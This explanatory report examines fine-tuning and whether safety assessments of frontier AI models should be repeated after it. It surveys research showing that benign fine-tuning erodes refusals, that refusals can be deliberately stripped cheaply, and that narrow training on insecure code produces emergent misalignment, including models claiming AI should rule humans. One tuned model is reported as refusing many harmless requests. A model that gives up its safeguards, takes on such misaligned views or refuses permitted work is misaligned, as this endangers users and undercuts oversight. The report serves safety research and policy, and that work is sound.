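# Fine-tuning and the question of repeat safety assessments for covered AI models

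## What is fine-tuning, and why is it treated as a routine step?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. A law firm might train a general-purpose language model a little longer on its own contracts so that it drafts clauses in the firm's style. Developers also fine-tune their own models, both before and after release. Fine-tuning is cheap and very common, and most people who do it regard it as ordinary adaptation, closer to configuring software than to building it.

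When a large model is new, its developer tests it for dangerous abilities and records a judgement of the risk, voluntarily in some places and because the law requires it in others. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, used the term "covered model" for a model large enough to fall under such duties; later laws use the term "frontier model". The tests describe the model as it was when tested. Fine-tuning then produces a somewhat different model, so the people responsible have to decide whether the old assessment still holds or should be repeated, perhaps after every modification.

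### Weights and pretraining

A language model is a program that performs a long calculation. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by many tables of other numbers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers in the tables are the model's weights, or parameters, so a "70-billion-parameter model" has 70 billion of them. The rest of the program is short and much the same from one model to the next. Nearly all the difference between a model that is good at French and one that isn't is in the weights.

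A model's weights start out random, and pretraining sets their values. Training software runs text through the model, looks up the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If the model gave the right token a 10% chance, the error is 2.30; if an adjustment raises the chance to 12%, the error falls to 2.12. Over trillions of tokens, these small shifts produce a model that can continue almost any kind of text, including program code and chemistry. Nobody chose the model's abilities one by one, which is a large part of why developers have to test for them afterwards.

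After pretraining, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful ones. The developer then fine-tunes it to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse harmful requests. Safety assessments rely partly on these refusals, which are stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who can train the model further can change them, on purpose or by accident.

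### The main kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind. The tuner collects examples of requests paired with good responses, and the training software adjusts the model much as in pretraining, usually counting only the errors on the response. A few thousand examples can be enough to teach the model a format or a tone.

In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. In the older version, the developer trains a separate model to predict these choices, then trains the main model to score well with that predictor. A newer version, direct preference optimization (DPO), omits the predictor and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference so that the tuned model does not drift too far from it.

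In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a procedure scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. When the score comes from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike the other kinds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning does not require anyone to supply the right answer in advance, only a way to recognise it.

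Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of doing any of these with far fewer trainable numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA freezes them and trains a small add-on, an adapter, whose output the program adds to that of the frozen tables. Suppose one table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. In place of a free adjustment to each, LoRA restricts the change to a product of two thin tables:

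W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank. B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

The main saving is in memory. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, the software that adjusts the weights tracks far fewer quantities when it updates only an adapter. In a common set-up, full fine-tuning needs around 16 bytes per weight, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs more than a terabyte. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 140 gigabytes and the trainable part adds less than ten. Adapters are also small files that are easy to store and share.

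The 0.8% counts only the numbers that the tuner trains, but adding BA to W can change nearly all of W's 16.8 million entries. The method restricts the pattern of the change, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns. It puts no particular limit on how much the model's behaviour shifts.

Some modifications change a model's weights without training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of two or more models. Neither is fine-tuning, but both appear in the same statistics, and a copy of a model may well have gone through several of these operations in turn.

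### How much computing it takes

A widely used rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at 6 × parameters × tokens. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Running a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which gives 2 of the 6. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more. (LoRA skips part of the backward step, so its multiplier is nearer 4, and models that use only some of their weights for each token need correspondingly less.)

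Take a 70-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 10 million tokens, which might be 20,000 worked examples of 500 tokens each. One pass through the data costs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the bill, sets the threshold for a covered model at more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute and a training cost above $100 million. The fine-tuning run is about 24 million times smaller than the compute threshold. A server with eight chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish the run in about 22 minutes but would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

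The comparison slightly understates fine-tuning's share of computing, because a 70-billion-parameter model is not normally a covered model. Pretraining one on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters, all in use for every token, would exceed the threshold if it were pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The parameter count cancels when this figure is divided by the pretraining compute, so fine-tuning's share is 10 million tokens out of 17 trillion, or less than one part in a million.

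These figures are for fine-tuning by a customer or a hobbyist. A leading developer's work on its own model between pretraining and release can be much larger, with reinforcement learning occupying large clusters for weeks. Both are called fine-tuning, so a rule that refers to "fine-tuning" without specifying its size covers both.

### Who fine-tunes, and how many modified models exist

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who has access to its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders can only send the model text and get text back. The developer can train the model further at any time. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the tuned version without holding its weights. This arrangement lets the developer inspect the data, test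 the tuned model and withdraw it.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to a notice dated 8 May 2026 on its page *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*. New users can no longer join, but existing users can keep training models for some months. Fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and do what they like with them. A person or company that modifies a model another party developed is a downstream modifier. Downstream modifiers no longer need their own hardware. In October 2025, the start-up Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a paid service that fine-tunes customers' models with LoRA on the company's own clusters and recovers automatically when a run fails (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By December, Tinker was open to everyone and its list of models included Kimi K2,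 an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

People use these tools for many purposes. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) selected a varied test set from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models. The set included models tuned for programming, calling outside software, cybersecurity, and screening other models' text ("guardrail" models). It also included models deliberately trained on harmful data and models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. Because Han and Takahashi chose for variety, the set shows the range of purposes but not how common each is. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring survey of open models, also mentions public institutions that tune models on local data under national law.

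Most model counts come from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts the largest public collection of models. The site held 631,866 models in April 2024, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024). In June 2026 its counter showed 2,977,069. That total includes original models, fine-tunes, quantized copies and abandoned experiments.

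Estimates of the number of modified models vary with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face put the derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which lists 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives added each day through the first seven months of the year. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Across all families, there appear to be several hundred thousand publicly listed derivatives, but nobody has an exact number for the fine-tunes among them.

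*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and traced which were derived from which. It found around 191,000 links in which an uploader had recorded one model as a fine-tune of another. The true number must be higher, since many uploaders record nothing and a company that tunes a model for internal use has no reason to upload it. Some chains ran to nearly 40 generations, each model a modification of the one before. A parent's model card (the page that describes a model's making and use) is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. The documentation often doesn't show what has changed since the original model.

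Many of these models are hardly used. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, by the site's count, and the top 200 models account for almost half of all downloads. But modified models make up a substantial share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) breaks down downloads by how each model was made, with supervised fine-tunes accounting for 21%, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized copies for 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times.

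### What a safety assessment contains

"Safety assessment" is a loose term, and whether fine-tuning invalidates an assessment depends on which part of it you consider. Assessments commonly include four parts, and fine-tuning could affect each in a different way.

Capability tests aim to measure the most a model can do. Testers give it tasks related to, for example, biological weapons or computer intrusion, and try to bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation, using careful prompts, software tools and sometimes their own fine-tuning. If the elicitation was weak, a low score is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

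Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it stays within its assigned task, deceives its user or takes drastic steps without permission. A model's capability does not determine how well it behaves.

Safeguard tests check the trained refusals, request and response filters, and account monitoring that are meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. Testers try to get past these safeguards and record how often they succeed. Only the refusals are part of the weights. The filters and monitoring belong to the service around the model, so they are absent when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

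The risk judgement is a written conclusion about whether it is acceptable to release the model in a particular way to particular people. It draws on the tests and on other facts, such as who will have access. It normally relies on a safety margin, which is the gap between the model's measured capability and the level the developer considers dangerous. This margin has to be large enough to cover any later improvements in capability.

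SB 1047 would have made most of this compulsory. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

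Keeping the parts separate is useful because a single fine-tune can improve some and worsen others. Han and Takahashi score every model on four scales: compliance with harmful requests, help with cyber misuse, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. A programming version of a small Llama model scored 12.4 points below the standard instruction-following version on general ability and 12.6 points better on accepting harmless requests. An average of the two would have shown almost no change.

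### Why it passes for a light step

People give four main reasons for treating fine-tuning lightly: it costs little, it uses a tiny share of the original computing, it is common daily practice, and it usually serves a narrow purpose. All four are broadly true of the typical case, but they only suggest that fine-tuning is a small job. Safety assessors need to know how much difference it makes.

Cost is the clearest example. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives the price of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Tinker as $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026, so training on the 10-million-token dataset from earlier would cost $4.40. Huynh, who writes for a cloud company, adds that renting the chips directly is even cheaper for small models. The low price is a good argument against requiring an expensive legal procedure for every run. But if it is evidence about risk at all,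 it suggests more risk, because many people can afford a change that costs a few dollars, including people who want to remove the model's refusals.

Lawmakers chose a FLOP threshold for covered models because the computing spent on pretraining is a rough guide to what a model can do. Computing is a less reliable guide to the effect of fine-tuning, because the tuned model starts with everything it gained in pretraining and the figure of 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP measures only the last step. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens probably can't teach a model a large new science, but changing what the model will do with the science it already has could take much less training.

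There is direct evidence that a model's behaviour can shift with no training. Han and Takahashi built a patch meant to restore caution in fine-tuned models. It requires no training and changes the weights by an update of rank 1, the smallest possible, which would be 8,192 numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 table above. Across eight variants of a small Llama model, the patch raised the average score for resisting harmful requests by about 8.5 points. This was a repair, and the models were small, but it is hard to see why a change of that size could only make a model more cautious.

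People have made several hundred thousand derivatives without a known catastrophe. This is some evidence that fine-tuning is safe, but it is weaker than it seems because most of these models are small. The median open model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, according to figures that Hugging Face reproduces, which is far too few for a covered-model law to apply. A model too weak to help with a serious attack still can't help with one if fine-tuning removes its refusals, so we can learn little from its record about a frontier model without refusals. Documentation is also so thin that most modified models have no test results that could have revealed a problem short of a disaster.

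The last reason is fine-tuning's narrow purpose, which is probably the reason most tuners would give first. Someone who trains a model on insurance claims wants only better handling of insurance claims. But the model uses the same weights for every response, so an adjustment that lowers the error on claims forms may also change the response to a question about explosives, whatever the tuner intended. Of the four reasons, this one comes closest to a claim about risk, and it is the one researchers can test, by tuning models on harmless data and then checking whether they still refuse harmful requests.

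## Does fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards when nobody intends it to?

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. On tests of harmful requests, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to tens of percentage points. Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models on harmless data and then tested them with harmful requests.

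### The 2023 experiments

The two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Both refused nearly all harmful requests before fine-tuning. The training data were ordinary. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about pictures. The team used LLaVA-Instruct only on Llama. Each training run made one pass through a dataset, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

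Qi and colleagues measured the effect with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share that got a 5.

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. With Dolly it went from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama started lower and rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly and from zero to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.)

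Larger adjustments at each training step, or smaller batches of examples, generally weakened safeguards more. More passes through Alpaca did not necessarily raise the rate of harmful answers further, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at writing a competent harmful answer. In all the runs on harmless data, refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, so a short test without those subjects would have understated the problem.

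The team also tried to fix this by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. Adding 250 such examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Both rates are still about four times that of the original model.

### What newer models show

Both of those models are now old, and developers have changed their safety training since. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used Alpaca and Dolly again to fine-tune a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run. In every combination, the tuned models complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original did. The size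 of the increase varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, a Llama model might comply with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

After tuning, both the Mistral and Llama models complied more often when testers asked for hate speech. The hate speech that the tuned Mistral model wrote was also more toxic on average than the original model's, while the average toxicity of what the Llama model wrote changed much less.

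Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used narrower training data. One dataset had about 8,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other had about 62,000 requests paired with database queries. The table shows the percentage of malicious instructions that led to a harmful response.

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 passes | Maths, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
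|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 14.5 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 52.8 |

The larger effect of training on code, compared with arithmetic, could come from the subject or from the amount of training. The code set is nearly eight times larger, so five passes through it involve about 310,000 examples, against 160,000 for twenty passes through the maths. Twenty passes is also more than most of the other studies here used, which was between one and five.

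A second study found much less damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, using LoRA with four settings, and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then declined. After the fifth and last pass, only the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was less safe on average than before. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started with a high rate of harmful responses, was safer. The last pass is the relevant one in practice because accuracy on the task was generally highest then, and a tuner would normally keep the most accurate version.

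These results may be compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Both teams trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of maths problems. Zhang's figure rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the data, and an average over several datasets could easily hide a rise of that size. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had no programming data, where Zhang's team saw its largest losses. Some of Vishnubhotla's results are doubtful because the grading software marked many meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

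### Why harmless training can undo a refusal

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so whether a model refuses depends largely on how its answer opens. An answer that opens with "I can't help with" will almost always continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, start by" will probably go on to give the help. Safety training can therefore score well just by making refusing openings very likely, without much changing what the model would write after a compliant one. Researchers call this shallow alignment, and Han and Takahashi list it among the explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safeguards.

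Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time when someone asks for a particular poison, odds of 99 to 1. Answers in a dataset like Alpaca nearly always begin by helping, so training on it makes helpful openings more likely in general. If the odds of a helpful opening rise twentyfold, the odds of refusal drop to about 5 to 1, and the model complies one time in six. These numbers are only illustrative, but a shift in the first few words could produce a large change in the harmful-response rate while leaving the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

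A comparison of defences by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into twenty passes of code training, Llama 3.1's harmful-response rate ended at 38.5%, compared with 45.0% without them. With DeepAlign, a method that also trains the model to refuse from a point several tokens into an answer, the rate was 25.0%. That is still far above the original model's 1.5%, so either DeepAlign works only partly or something besides the opening words is involved.

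One possible explanation is that harmless and harmful answers often share a form. A recipe for bread and a recipe for a poison are both numbered steps in a confident tone, and a model probably represents those shared features in the same way. Training it to give the first could then make it more likely to give the second. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues that searched for the harmless examples that most weaken safeguards. These tended to be lists, bullet points and mathematical formats, which fits an explanation based on form better than one based on subject matter.

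The same collision has a mathematical form. The gradient of an error is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that error fastest, so training moves the weights a small step η the opposite way. If g_task is the gradient for the new task and g_safety the gradient for the error on refusals, one step of task training changes the error on refusals by approximately

−η (g_safety · g_task).

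The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. When it is negative, the whole expression is positive, so a step that makes the model better at maths also makes it slightly worse at refusing. These small declines in refusal add up over thousands of steps.

Zhang and colleagues measured the safety and task gradients and found that they often point in different directions. The safety gradients lay along only a few directions, while the task gradients spread over many. The researchers then modified fine-tuning to remove the part of each step that conflicts with the safety directions. They report that this method preserved performance on the task and recovered nearly all of the original safety. Its success is better evidence for the mechanism than the correlation alone.

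Other findings fit less neatly. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites work in which the directions that matter for safety overlapped with those that matter for general ability, which would make clean removal difficult. Han and Takahashi compared the main direction associated with refusal in each public fine-tune with the same direction in its original model. On a scale where 1 means no change of direction, their small Llama variants ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. But the amount of change was only weakly related to how much worse a model did on their tests, and one programming model with almost no change had the largest overall loss in its family. So tuners can't yet replace behavioural tests with this kind of inspection of the weights.

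The third and simplest explanation is forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new ones, and a dataset of insurance claims contains nothing that would preserve the model's refusals. Fraser and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning a Llama model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, with the human-written answers replaced by the model's own. The harmful-response rate was far lower than with the human answers. After one pass on the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, though it became slightly less safe with more training.

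The result rules out the idea that the process of fine-tuning causes the damage by itself, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from content that is new to the model. But the same result would also be expected if the damage depended on how much the weights change. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them leaves little error to correct and barely changes the weights.

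Qi and colleagues also raised the possibility of a tension between being helpful and being harmless, which an unintended result in Paramkusham's experiments illustrates. He trained an adapter on 10,000 preferred responses from an Anthropic dataset that developers use to make models helpful and harmless. He expected the adapter to protect refusals, but most of the responses turned out to be helpful answers. Applied alone to Google's 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the adapter raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

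### Emergent misalignment

In all of these cases, the model does something harmful because a user asks for it. Some narrow training can also make a model misbehave when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. As Fraser and colleagues recount, the models then misbehaved on a number of unrelated questions, an effect Betley's team named emergent misalignment. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice or the view that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions. The open-weight models in the study mostly showed a weaker effect. The later journal version, in *Nature*, gives rates of up to 50%.

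The control datasets help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did models trained on insecure code that the user in each example had requested for a computer security class. The code in that second control was just as flawed, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The more likely cause is what the original examples imply about the assistant, which gives harmful code to unsuspecting users.

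Researchers at OpenAI later found internal features in affected models that fit this reading. One, which they called a toxic persona feature, most strongly influenced whether a model became misaligned. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect.

Repair may be less complete in other cases. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that takes in pictures as well as text. After narrow training on a dataset called Faces, the model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the image it was shown, and the response received a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, it gave a judgmental, stereotyped description that scored 55. This is a single example, and describing the wrong picture may reflect confusion more than misalignment.

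The emergent misalignment results are less informative about the typical business fine-tune than the Alpaca results, because insecure code is not harmless data. They are relevant to accidents, since a company that trains a model on its own old software may not know how many security flaws that software has. Fraser and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset was enough to reduce safety. But the programmers who wrote an old codebase were mostly trying to write good code, and the controls suggest that this intent matters.

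### Medicine, law, finance and code

Few companies would pay to train on Alpaca or Dolly, though both are convenient for research. Paramkusham used data closer to real work in three subjects: medicine (exam questions and research abstracts), law (court holdings and contract clauses), and finance (questions and news). He trained three small models on each subject, three times each, then sent them 200 harmful requests.

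TinyLlama, one of the three, refused none of the requests even before training, so training could not lower its refusal rate. The other two, Gemma 2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, became less likely to refuse after training on each of the three subjects, though most of the changes were small. The largest came after medical training, when the share of requests Gemma did not refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Legal training raised that share by less than two points for both models, and Gemma's 0.7-point rise amounts to one or two requests out of 200. When Paramkusham repeated the training with deliberately misleading material mixed in, the results were no worse overall. The average rise across both versions of the training was 3.3 points.

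He counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so some of the "failures" may be useless or off-topic answers. An earlier version of his paper reported that Llama's refusals collapsed after legal training, but this result disappeared once the software recognised curly apostrophes. On a separate test of truthfulness, medical and financial training lowered Gemma's score by between 5.6 and 6.9 points, while legal and financial training raised Llama's by about 2.

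*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found a more mixed result when it compared 14 medical models, already built and published by others, with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model had to plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot and was given 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Seven of the 14 medical models violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

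Whether safety rose or fell depended on who had done the tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, and the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. These results offer limited reassurance because many of the counterparts were already unsafe. Llama models, on which many of the medical models were based, violated medical ethics in 81% of cases on average, so fine-tuning had limited room to make them worse. Planning for a robot also differs from answering in a chat, and refusals that work in one may not carry over to the other.

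The public derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested come closest to showing what happens in practice. They include eight small Llama variants, one of which is the raw pretrained model, which never had the safety training. The other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average than the standard instruction-following version at resisting harmful requests. Including the pretrained model, which scored 17.5 points lower, raises the average loss to 4.9 points. Six of the seven scored lower, three of them by two points or less, and the seventh scored 6.2 points higher. On help with cyber misuse, three of the seven got worse and four improved.

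Two of the four small Qwen variants became worse at resisting harmful requests and two became better. A programming model lost 13.5 points and a model deliberately trained on harmful data lost 2.7, while a guardrail model gained 0.5 and a model for calling outside software gained 18.5. The last model also became 30 points worse at accepting harmless requests, so its gain seems to come largely from refusing more requests of all kinds.

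Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models, so their averages do not estimate how often public fine-tuning weakens safeguards. Their three automated judges all agreed on only 22% of the items, and they treat the exact point differences as rough. Deliberately removing an open-weight model's refusals, as the maker of one Llama variant had done, can be cheap and very effective. Fraser and colleagues cite one study in which the altered models refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions.

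Nearly all the open models in these studies have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion or so that a covered model might have. Some evidence suggests that larger models hold up better. Only the smallest model got worse in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, and MedGemma improved at the larger of its two sizes. But Han and Takahashi's four variants of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 2.3 points on average at resisting harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that a leading developer had trained for safety, lost far more in 2023 than the much smaller models did in most of the 2026 tests. A covered model's size alone is therefore a poor reason to assume that its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

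## How much can fine-tuning add to what a model can do?

On a narrow task, fine-tuning can improve a model as much as a many-fold increase in pretraining would, often using less than 1% of the original computing. Much of this improvement seems to come from abilities the original model already had but rarely showed. Teaching a model an ability it lacks is harder, although reinforcement learning can sometimes do it.

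Whether an ability is latent or absent matters for safety. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing. Before fine-tuning, a model can get the same test score in either case.

### Bringing out an ability and teaching one

Suppose a model solves problems of a certain kind in one attempt out of a hundred. A tester who allows one attempt per problem will probably conclude that the model can't solve them. If fine-tuning then raises the success rate to 90%, the score jumps, even though the model could produce the solutions all along. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this capability elicitation. They call it capability creation when training lets a model do something it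 couldn't do before within a realistic number of attempts. The definition needs this limit because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle it might produce almost anything.

The usual way to tell the two apart is to give the original model many attempts. Researchers write pass@k for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

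1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 1,024. If the original model catches up with the tuned one as the number of attempts grows, the tuning mainly brought out an existing ability. If the original still fails after a thousand attempts at a problem the tuned model solves in a few, the tuning probably taught the tuned model something new.

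*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 school problems that the original had got wrong when it always picked its most probable next token. The researchers then gave the original 64 attempts at each problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It solved about 24% of them on one attempt, 78% within eight and all 29 within 64. Longer training improved the model's reasoning modestly, but most of the gain came from formatting its answers better.

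Li and Liu's mathematics explains how a rare response can become the usual one. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good responses and also penalise the model for drifting from the original. Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y, R(y) the reward for it, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of the training gives each response a probability proportional to

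p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and earns one point more than any alternative. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so the good response appears about 96% of the time. If its original probability had been zero, no reward could have raised it. In practice, the model has to produce a response during training before it can be rewarded, so a response with a tiny probability may never become more likely.

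Still, reinforcement learning can combine a model's existing skills into new procedures. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what its pretraining data contained. They then gave it puzzles and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The step-by-step solutions to the harder puzzles exceeded the output length limit, so the model had to find shortcuts.

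On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each, while the tuned model solved such puzzles reliably within 16. After 1,024 failures on a puzzle, the original model's success rate on it is probably below about 0.3%, but not necessarily zero. But the team could also check every step, and found that the tuned model had combined single rules into valid shortcuts and reused them. A simpler method, training the model on its own successful attempts, worked faster at first but then levelled off. The main result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to simplify logic circuits.

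The same fine-tuning can add to what a model can do on one kind of task and not on another. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a model tuned by reinforcement learning to use a search tool. On pure maths, the original and the tuned model each solved 84 problems within 64 attempts, including three that the other missed. On another category of task, the tuned model solved 81% and the original 77%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems lowered the figure to 73%.

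One reason for the mixed results is that common forms of reinforcement learning compare several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is no success to compare with the failures, so the model learns nothing from the reward. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a little guidance from a teacher on a few problems near the limit of the model's ability produced some successes to learn from. Training then increased the range of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

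*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how often reinforcement learning creates new ability. It cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovered much of the gain from this training. This suggests that much of the gain came from ability the model already had.

Elicitation can be just as dangerous as creation, though. A mathematician can check 64 attempted solutions and keep the correct one, but a novice who gets 64 sets of instructions for a dangerous procedure can't tell which would work. A model that is right once in 64 times is therefore of little use to him. Fine-tuning that made the same model right nine times out of ten would teach it nothing new by Li and Liu's definition, but it would make the model far more useful to him.

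### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point rise on a maths test and a ten-point rise on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement:

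compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one.

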